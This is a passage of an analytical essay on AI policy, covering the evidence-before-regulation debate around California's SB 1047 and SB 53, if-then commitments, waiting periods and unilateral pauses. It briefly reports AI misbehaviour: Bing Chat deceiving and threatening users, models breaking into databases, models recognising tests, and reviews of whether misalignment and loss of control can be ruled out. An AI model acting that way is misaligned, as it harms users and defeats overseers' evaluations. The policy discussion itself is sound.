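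Governments can also invest in the means to slow AI development before they agree on how fast it should go. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy paper in which RAND, a US research institute, advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. The spending would cover AI safety research, ways to monitor developers at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. The AI employees who asked in July for the means to slow development wanted something similar. Such preparations cost far less than a pause and delay few cures, so they are worth having at much lower estimates of the risk. But they help only if somebody uses them in time, and a government that waits for unmistakable evidence of danger may act too late to benefit from them.

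## The demand for evidence before regulation

Many researchers and politicians think that legislators should have good evidence of a danger before they restrict AI developers. The best-known fight over this principle concerned California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener explained that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test those models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. They would have had to take reasonable steps against any such ability they found, but they would not have needed a licence. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill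 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### The case for waiting

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics set out the principle in general terms. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal" policy needs evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They wrote that major legislation may do more harm than good without a clear understanding of the risk.

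Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, had already applied a similar argument to SB 1047, in a letter to Wiener published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Developers had no standardized test to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a "critical harm", but the bill would have made them liable on the assumption that such tests existed. She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She also expected companies to stop openly releasing models, which many smaller companies build on, if they could be liable for what other people did with them. A week later, she and seven other Californian members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, saying it offered "very little public safety benefit",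 as GovTech reported.

Wiener replied that the federal standards agency had already drafted guidance and that the largest companies had publicly promised to do this kind of testing. He argued that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never legislate. He is right that standards for such a fast-changing technology will remain unsettled for a long time. But a developer who is liable under an unsettled standard may not learn what it required until a court decides, so Lofgren's objection has some force against the liability provisions. It has less force against the testing itself, because developers improve tests by running them. On the neglected harms, Wiener answered that California's legislature was considering some 30 AI bills, including ones on deepfakes and automated decisions, and didn't expect any one of them to solve every problem.

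In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He did not specify how much evidence would have been enough. He also objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, which he said could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's call for safety protocols, because the bill mainly required developers to write, publish and follow protocols of their own choosing.

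### Marginal risk

The academics and Lofgren's allies wanted evidence of marginal risk, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend studying. This is the risk that AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology such as search engines.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 untrained people try to make a dangerous pathogen with textbooks and a search engine, and one succeeds. If two succeed when they also have an AI model, the model's marginal risk is one in 10,000. If 50 succeed, it is 49 in 10,000. A model that only repeats what is already in textbooks and search results adds almost no risk, however alarming its answers look. Researchers can estimate marginal risk by giving two groups a harmless version of the same task and letting only one group use the model.

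Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses the term more strictly in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He means a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental change of policy, as internet worms once did. He would keep the existing rules until researchers understand how AI's risks differ in this way from those of other computer systems. He admits that, as an investor, he is biased and should not lead the discussion (Fortune, 2024). His evidence includes two false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far stronger models were then in public use for years with little effect on security. Others predicted that deepfakes would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example.

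Those failures are a reason to discount similar warnings, but they involved much weaker systems than today's. Casado wrote in 2024 that discussion of AI's marginal risks was still mostly hypothetical. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) could list as documented facts that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had broken into outside databases. The evidence in biology is less direct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. That shows the model has relevant knowledge, but not how many more novices would succeed in a laboratory with its help.

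The choice of baseline can also hide a large risk. If each of ten successive models raises the novices' success rate by a fifth over the previous one, each increase looks small, but together they raise the rate about sixfold. For loss of control, comparing AI with older technology does not help estimate the risk. Search engines do not break into other companies on their own, so almost all of the risk is marginal risk.

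### What they would do in the meantime

Few of these authors ask governments to do nothing.

| Who | What should wait | What governments should do now |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Highly committal policy | Fund research on risks; study disclosure rules and a registry of capable models; set up early warning and reports of harm |
| Lofgren | Most of SB 1047 | Protect whistleblowers; support public computing for research; address harms that are already demonstrable |
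| Newsom | Rules that ignore how AI systems are actually developing | Adopt safety protocols; have experts analyse the risks; regulate specific, known risks |
| Casado | New kinds of regulation | Apply the policies that already cover computer systems; study marginal risk |

In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, Andreessen Horowitz later argued that governments should enforce existing criminal, civil rights and consumer law when someone uses AI to break it, and pass new laws only for clearly defined marginal risks. This works for voice-cloning fraud, because fraud is already a crime and the police can look for a culprit. It is less useful if a model causes harm that nobody intended, or harm so great that punishing someone afterwards achieves little.

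Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a "blueprint" that matches possible findings to policy responses in advance. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that this was the right test of sincerity, because anyone who demands evidence should be willing to name the evidence that would change their mind.

### Why the existing evidence is skewed

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policy needs evidence, but they object to treating the evidence available today as a fair sample of what there is to know.

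Companies decide what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so other developers could not learn from them. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) also cites a report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark and released a different version.

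Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly count a model's openly racist statements, but subtle associations that affect how the model describes different groups are harder to detect. Standard tests may not measure harm at all. One systematic study found that many tests of harmlessness mostly measured a model's general ability. Most AI researchers come from a few countries, and a test they design around race and gender may not cover caste or religious conflict in India.

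No one can study past cases of a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Casper and colleagues fear that a good safety record could mislead AI developers in the same way.

Finally, the companies that face regulation pay for much of the research. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few leading universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Casper and colleagues note that five of the seventeen academics who called for a high evidentiary standard had industry ties that their article did not list. The five included a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of AI companies. The article later acknowledged that some authors had other affiliations but did not name those affiliations.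 Readers should have known about these interests, though failing to disclose them does not make the argument wrong.

These biases can make the risks of AI look larger or smaller than they are. AI companies often publicise dangers in their own models, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. The biases therefore do not prove that the true risk is higher than the published evidence suggests, but they make a lack of such evidence a poor reason for confidence, particularly about systems that only their makers can examine.

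### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should make developers produce better evidence. They distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Scientists' limited knowledge of an ingredient may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to require a label.

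A rule that bans AI models has to be more exact than one that only requires companies to register. Training cost is a crude guide to danger, as Newsom complained. A law that used it to ban models would ban some harmless ones and permit some dangerous ones, but if the law used it only to decide who must register, a mistake would usually mean some unnecessary paperwork for a company.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives, none of which requires a government to decide first which risk matters most. They fall into four groups.

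- **Institutions:** a public institute studies risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice.
- **Documentation:** developers register their most capable systems and record basic facts about them. They assess the risks, let an independent party do the same, and report their plans for reducing those risks. They also monitor systems after release and document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures.
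- **Accountability:** the authorities see all of these documents and the public sees redacted versions. Courts can compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- **Risk-reducing practices:** developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers.

Having to document risks can change how companies behave even before anybody reads the documents. Companies now have a reason not to write a danger down, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A legal guide quoted by Casper and colleagues warns companies about engineers who mention a design flaw in an email. If the law requires every developer to assess risks in writing, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and a careless assessment may look bad beside a competitor's careful one.

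In February 2025 the three researchers checked seven jurisdictions against the list of 15 objectives. The EU fully met nine and partly met five. The United States fully met only one, through its AI Safety Institute. None of the seven let courts compare developers' documents.

### Is the burden small?

Casper and colleagues dispute the complaint that these requirements are too burdensome. They argue that process rules are far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding steps. They do not estimate the cost. Registration should be cheap, but independent assessment would cost more because outsiders need time, expertise and access to valuable confidential information.

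A fixed cost also takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 5% of a $100 million training budget but half of a $10 million one. OpenAI made this point in a 2025 letter to Newsom that Fortune (2026) quotes: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A threshold like the one in SB 1047 would exempt the smaller company, which answers most of the objection as long as legislators keep the threshold up to date.

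Process rules can turn into substantive ones. If a law makes developers follow their own published safety plans, and a plan forbids releasing a model without certain safeguards, the law can block that release. SB 1047 combined process rules, which required tests and published protocols, with a substantive requirement to take reasonable steps against any danger a developer found. Casper and colleagues' argument supports the process rules even when evidence is thin, but leaves open whether the substantive requirement is justified.

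Another worry is that reports will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. That is a good answer if the information is balanced, but incident reports collect harms and not benefits. A legislator who read only these reports would get a one-sided picture, as would one who read only company announcements.

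### Tobacco, oil and the internet

Casper and colleagues also distrust the demand for evidence because industries have misused it before. They ask readers to guess the source of three quotations. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965. Another is from the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from Lofgren's side of the argument over SB 1047. The three do sound alike, but that is only a reason to check the third, since a plea for more evidence can be reasonable in one debate even if it was dishonest in another.

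According to the California report, a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but publicly stressed the uncertainty and paid for organisations that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The first federal warning on cigarette packets came only in 1966, and the companies lobbied to keep it to a single line. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

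The most important difference between AI and tobacco is the evidence of harm. Doctors in the 1950s could count deaths among smokers, and tobacco companies hid or disputed existing evidence. Nobody has shown that AI companies have comparable proof that their systems will cause a catastrophe. Several AI company leaders publicly warn of a catastrophe, whereas tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer. Hiscott mentions a cynical explanation for such warnings, which is that companies exaggerate the danger so that regulators will depend on them for advice. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues expressly decline to assume that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives.

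Oil is a closer comparison because it involved predictions. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Governments could have acted on models before the worst damage occurred. But those models used well-understood physics, and independent scientists were reaching the same results. Researchers have no model of that quality for loss of control over AI, so politicians have more reason to doubt forecasts about it than they had to doubt forecasts about warming.

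The California report's history of the internet may fit AI better than either. By the 1970s researchers were openly warning that computer systems were insecure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. Within a day it compromised 5–10% of all connected machines, and it disabled or slowed many of them. A court convicted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and they became harder to remove as businesses built on top of them. The evidence was public and no one had conspired to hide it, but policymakers dealt with single incidents instead of the design.

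The tobacco comparison does support disclosure. If only a company can study its product closely, its statement that there is no evidence of harm should carry little weight until someone else has examined the product.

### What the new laws have produced

After his veto, Newsom asked experts for advice, and they produced the California report of June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had also been the first author of the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard. The new report kept the emphasis on marginal risk but accepted a wider range of evidence, including simulations and historical cases. It observed that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Like Casper and colleagues, it recommended disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reports, so the two camps had largely converged on these measures.

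Senator Scott Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along those lines and announced the changes in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them. Before they release a new model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities and their assessment of catastrophic risks. According to Brookings, they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat.

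Other governments have similar rules. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but does not protect whistleblowers, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines that depend on the incident's severity. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law.

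California's law had an early public test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own published framework (Fortune, 2026). The framework called for special safeguards against misbehaving models once a model reached a "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had released such a model without them. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. Because the framework was public, outsiders could check OpenAI's conduct against it, though the dispute showed how loosely a company can word its promises. It produced evidence about OpenAI's compliance but little about how dangerous the model was.

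The second test was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A law meant to gather early evidence ought to cover this kind of event, but California told Mission Local that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that three clearly did not apply. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and LawAI was unsure whether the break-in qualified. The law defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which LawAI called an "exceptionally high bar" for a reporting duty that imposes little burden.

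Casper and colleagues' distinction explains what went wrong. A high threshold of harm makes sense before a government bans something. In a reporting rule, the same threshold excludes the near misses people could learn most from, such as a break-in that hurt no one. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees SB 53 protects, which may have cut off another source of information.

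The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta reported similar cases within days, and OpenAI then asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fortune noted that stricter rules could also give OpenAI an advantage over smaller competitors. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build the capacity to check what companies report. Independent checkers may be hard to find. One person who worked on their study has since moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI.

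LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September 2026, amid alarm over these incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards. Some of the empirical evidence he had asked for in 2024 was now available, but it had not come through the law he signed to produce it.

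## Triggers, waiting periods and pauses

When Newsom ordered new safety rules in September 2026, he was reacting to past incidents. Governments and companies can also make if-then commitments in advance, promising to take a stated protective step if a stated danger sign appears. People who disagree about the danger can make the same promise, because those who never expect to see the sign don't think they will have to act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to set danger thresholds for their own models.

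Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes developers' abilities to make progress safely, track how much risk they are running, and hold back when they need to. He works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity. An if-then commitment makes holding back depend on tracking the risk, so it can work no better than the tests for danger.

### The parts of a commitment

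The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for these promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published in 2024. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this would have to hold it back until it had made sure that users could not easily get such help from the model.

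Karnofsky argued that commitments like this don't restrict harmless models and give developers a reason to prepare safeguards before they need them. He wanted companies to start with imperfect commitments and improve them, because safety standards in other industries took decades to mature. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025, so he has a personal stake in a policy that lets careful developers keep building AI models.

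A commitment needs a danger sign, a test for it, a response, and someone who decides whether the sign has appeared. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy had all four. One of its danger signs was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which would be a step towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic tested for this ability by giving its models research tasks, and treated the ability as absent if a model scored below set thresholds. If a model had the ability, the company would put strong protections against theft in place and write a case showing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The chief executive and an officer in charge of the policy decided whether a model had the ability.

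A commitment also needs a rule for unclear results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. That approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, but adding safeguards was a fairly small sacrifice. A company might be less willing to treat an unclear result as a danger sign if it then had to stop training.

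### Waiting for the sign

In a 2023 online forum debate about pausing AI, one participant argued that a pause should depend on such tests. Regulators would stop a developer from building more capable systems once its models came too close to a dangerous ability. For example, they might act when AI agents could do 80% of the tasks needed to copy themselves without human help, with 80% reliability. The developer could continue only after showing that the danger would not arise.

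The participant preferred a conditional pause to an immediate ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4, partly because, as Amodei argued, researchers would have stronger models to study. A later pause might also last longer, because people would accept it more readily after seeing clearer evidence of danger. Support for a conditional pause would also be easier to win, since nobody has to give up something they are already doing. The participant admitted that a conditional pause is harder to explain and easier for companies to game, and that it could begin too late, but thought a low enough threshold would make that last risk tiny.

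A critic replied that governments could not wait for the sign before starting work. Treaties take years to negotiate, and even a law may not take effect until months after it passes. This objection is strong when the response needs international agreement, as a worldwide pause does, but weaker when a company only has to switch on safeguards it has already built.

Events since then have partly supported the case for waiting. After the incidents of mid-2026, many more people in the industry wanted to slow down. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. But no treaty was ready when this evidence emerged.

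### Why a trigger may not work

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that the tests could no longer rule that ability out. According to the model's system card, a document Anthropic publishes with each release, the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The employees knew the work well but were judging their own employer's product.

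Loss of control is harder to test for than research skill. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

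Even a perfect test gives warning only when someone runs it. Suppose a company tests its models every three months. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI agents could complete doubled every seven months on average. At that rate, it grows by about a third between tests. If it doubled every two months, it would nearly triple. The threshold must be low enough that a model that passes one test cannot become dangerous before the next. When progress speeds up, the company has to test more often or lower the threshold, which will stop more harmless models.

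Companies can also change a threshold or the promised response as their models approach it. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards, it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated attacks by insiders. In February 2026 it replaced its whole policy and dropped the promise to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, reasoning that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. By August it had changed its threshold for automated AI research again, along with the one for new biological and chemical weapons.

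Some of these changes may have been improvements. Karnofsky expected companies to revise their commitments, and people who wrote a threshold in 2023 may have chosen the wrong ability to measure. But companies usually discover that a threshold is badly designed when their models are close to reaching it, which is also when they have the most to gain from moving it. Outsiders could judge a change more easily if the company had to give its reasons before running the tests, or if someone else had to approve the change.

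### Results that settle nothing

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They wrote the review for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of if-then policies. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

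Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's report and called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

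A risk that is low because models are weak stays low only until they improve, so Anthropic would need different evidence for a much more capable model. The review gives little reason to think the company has the methods to produce that evidence. Supporters of a pause can cite the review because Anthropic could not show that its models were aligned, while opponents can cite it because the risk was low anyway.

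Models that automate research raised a similar problem. Anthropic's February report put the risk of catastrophe from such models at "very low", but METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more information from inside the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

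The two findings are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But a company that has crossed such a threshold can point to the low risk as a reason to carry on as before, in which case the warning achieves nothing. To prevent this, the company has to promise to respond to the warning itself, whatever it thinks of the risk at the time.

### Asilomar

Researchers can also restrict their own work first and relax the restrictions as they learn more. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment.

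In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The committee acknowledged that it was worried about potential rather than demonstrated risk and that its request would delay valuable research. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

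About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead. Work judged riskier would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and scientists would still postpone a few of the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

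NIH scientists then tested the fear directly. In a high-security laboratory, they gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. As such results came in, the NIH relaxed its rules, and by the early 1980s had exempted most experiments.

Asilomar shows that scientists can voluntarily pause research on limited evidence and resume it when the evidence improves, which weakens the claim that a pause would never end. But the moratorium covered only a few experiments by a small number of researchers, most of whom had no company to protect, and the NIH could later withhold funding from anyone who ignored its rules. AI companies, by contrast, have raised enormous sums on the expectation that they will keep building more capable models.

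The biologists could also study the risks more safely than AI researchers can, using weakened bacteria and mouse viruses in sealed laboratories. Testing did not change how the bacteria behaved. AI researchers can study weaker models, but they don't know how well the results apply to superintelligence, and current models often recognise when they are being tested. Gene splicing turned out to be safer than many had feared. If the mice had fallen ill, the biologists would have had to keep restricting a promising technology for much longer, and nobody knows how well their agreement would have held.

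### What the proposals of late 2026 require

The proposals that company chiefs and their critics made in November and December 2026 differ in how much people would have to know before acting on them.

| Proposal | What starts the restraint | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier of capabilities | 14 days pass | Anthropic |
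| Amodei's proposed law | A company finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days pass, or more if an agency extends the wait | A government agency |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI reaches an agreed limit on how far it may exceed human ability | The developer shows that its safeguards are adequate | Laboratories, by agreement |
| Lifland's immediate pause | No further evidence | Researchers know with high confidence how to build safely, or talks with China fail | Governments |

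In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and general limits on the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models until a waiting period ended. AI already helps with tasks such as filtering data, and Amodei would leave much of this work unrestricted. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding.

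For a waiting period to apply, the regulator only has to establish that a model is much more capable than earlier ones, not that it is dangerous. Capability is easier to measure than whether a model would turn against people. But a company might improve its models in many small steps and argue that none of them was significant. Under the 14-day version, Anthropic decides whether a step is significant.

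Neither waiting period would delay AI much. Lifland modelled the effect of the 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. The median delay was about two months in reaching full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months in reaching AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If developers observed the 14-day wait throughout this period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are highly uncertain. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay AI by only two or three days.

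In a simpler calculation, Häggström finds that a 14-day wait for each model gains 84 days if people lose control of AI after six more generations of Anthropic's models. He considers this hopelessly inadequate, and objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do too. Besides delaying development, a 60-day wait would give evaluators time to examine a model before it helps design the next one. Amodei would also let the government block training that poses an unacceptable risk, which would still require officials to judge the danger. Lifland expects these judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature, but prefers them to letting companies decide for themselves.

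Altman and Brockman ask for harder evidence, because a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past one of their limits. Laboratories would revise the limits over time. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

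(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5, which is a better score. Anyone with access to a model can calculate its perplexity, but they can't tell from the score how the model will use its abilities. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning. Even with a better measure, laboratories would need to know which safeguards are adequate at each level of capability, and METR's October review suggests that they could not yet show this even for current models.

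Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The pause could begin without new evidence. If talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to keep the lead. Deciding whether to resume would require judging the Chinese government's intentions, which may be as hard as judging an AI system.

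Amodei rejects a pause and believes that companies can build AI safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This trigger depends on a change in Anthropic's own opinion. Amodei names no test that would bring about that change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition for stopping has been met or is close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that it can make the risks of AI very small.

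### Whether one company should stop alone

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage the risks. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that a company slowing down alone could make matters worse if less careful companies kept going. That autumn, bloggers and researchers argued about whether this was a good enough reason to keep developing AI.

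In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) opposes a view he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He defines it as the belief that companies worried about AI must stop, and their employees must quit, with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. His first choice, "Plan A", is a global pause lasting decades. If governments cannot agree on one, he favors "Plan C", in which the companies that take alignment most seriously get as far ahead as possible. Shortly before superintelligence, they would pause together and use their lead to do safety research with very advanced models, then release an aligned system just before careless rivals caught up. He admits that this plan is dangerous.

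On this view, a company is justified in continuing when the evidence is ambiguous, as long as it works for a mutual pause, because stopping early would waste a lead it may need later. Plan C is also an if-then commitment, and it requires companies to recognise that superintelligence is close and to know how far behind their rivals are. METR and Anthropic may already disagree about whether models have passed an early-warning threshold. If AI is improving itself quickly, a mistake of a few weeks could use up the whole lead.

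Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company's unilateral pause can be temporary. The company could announce that it has stopped capability research, define the pause to suit its own organisation, and move staff to alignment and products. If the others did not follow, it would resume training. He also disputes that companies will find it easier to promise a pause on the condition that their rivals pause too. To keep that promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what competitors are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do.

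Irving's plan does not remove the ambiguity, since the company must still decide whether its rivals have really followed. It does limit the cost of a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause by one company has a probability q of persuading the others to pause. If they do, the risk of catastrophe falls by 20 percentage points. If they don't, the company loses part of its lead and the risk rises by 2 points. The pause reduces the risk on average if

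q × 20 > (1 − q) × 2,

which is true when q is above about 9%. If the lost lead raised the risk by 10 points, q would have to be above 33%. Alexander thinks that many of the actions people propose hardly improve the chance of a global pause, and that a lead could be very valuable. Irving's pause is easier to justify than quitting for good because the company gives up less if nobody follows.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on AI companies. In his view, anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to keep going, so doubt about the danger counts in favour of stopping. But he agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that the world should also prepare for that case. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could hurt those preparations, but guesses, without being sure,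 that reasonable forms would help them.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts the judgement that a company is one of the careful ones. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) argues that Plan C amounts in practice to the openly nationalistic plan to win the race before foreigners do, because in both, people who believe they are the good guys hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys can. He thinks people should act in ways that would be good if everyone did the same, and a rule that lets each company race because it trusts itself lets all of them race. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

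Alexander answered that he wants a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. He never suggested pressing the better side to surrender if bargaining fails. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander comparing SURA to asking Ukraine to give up fighting because war is evil. Pace offers a different comparison, in which Mexican drug cartels plan to overthrow the government and a group of citizens builds its own army to do it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the citizens or arrest them too.

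The right comparison depends largely on how much safer a superintelligence would be if a careful company built it. If it would be far safer, the company has something worth defending, as Ukraine does. If nobody knows how to control such a system, careful and careless companies would create much the same danger. Anthropic presents itself as one of the careful companies, but in their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues attributed its low risk mainly to the limits of its models. Those limits would be gone by the time Plan C took effect.

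## Open letters, expert surveys and whose word counts

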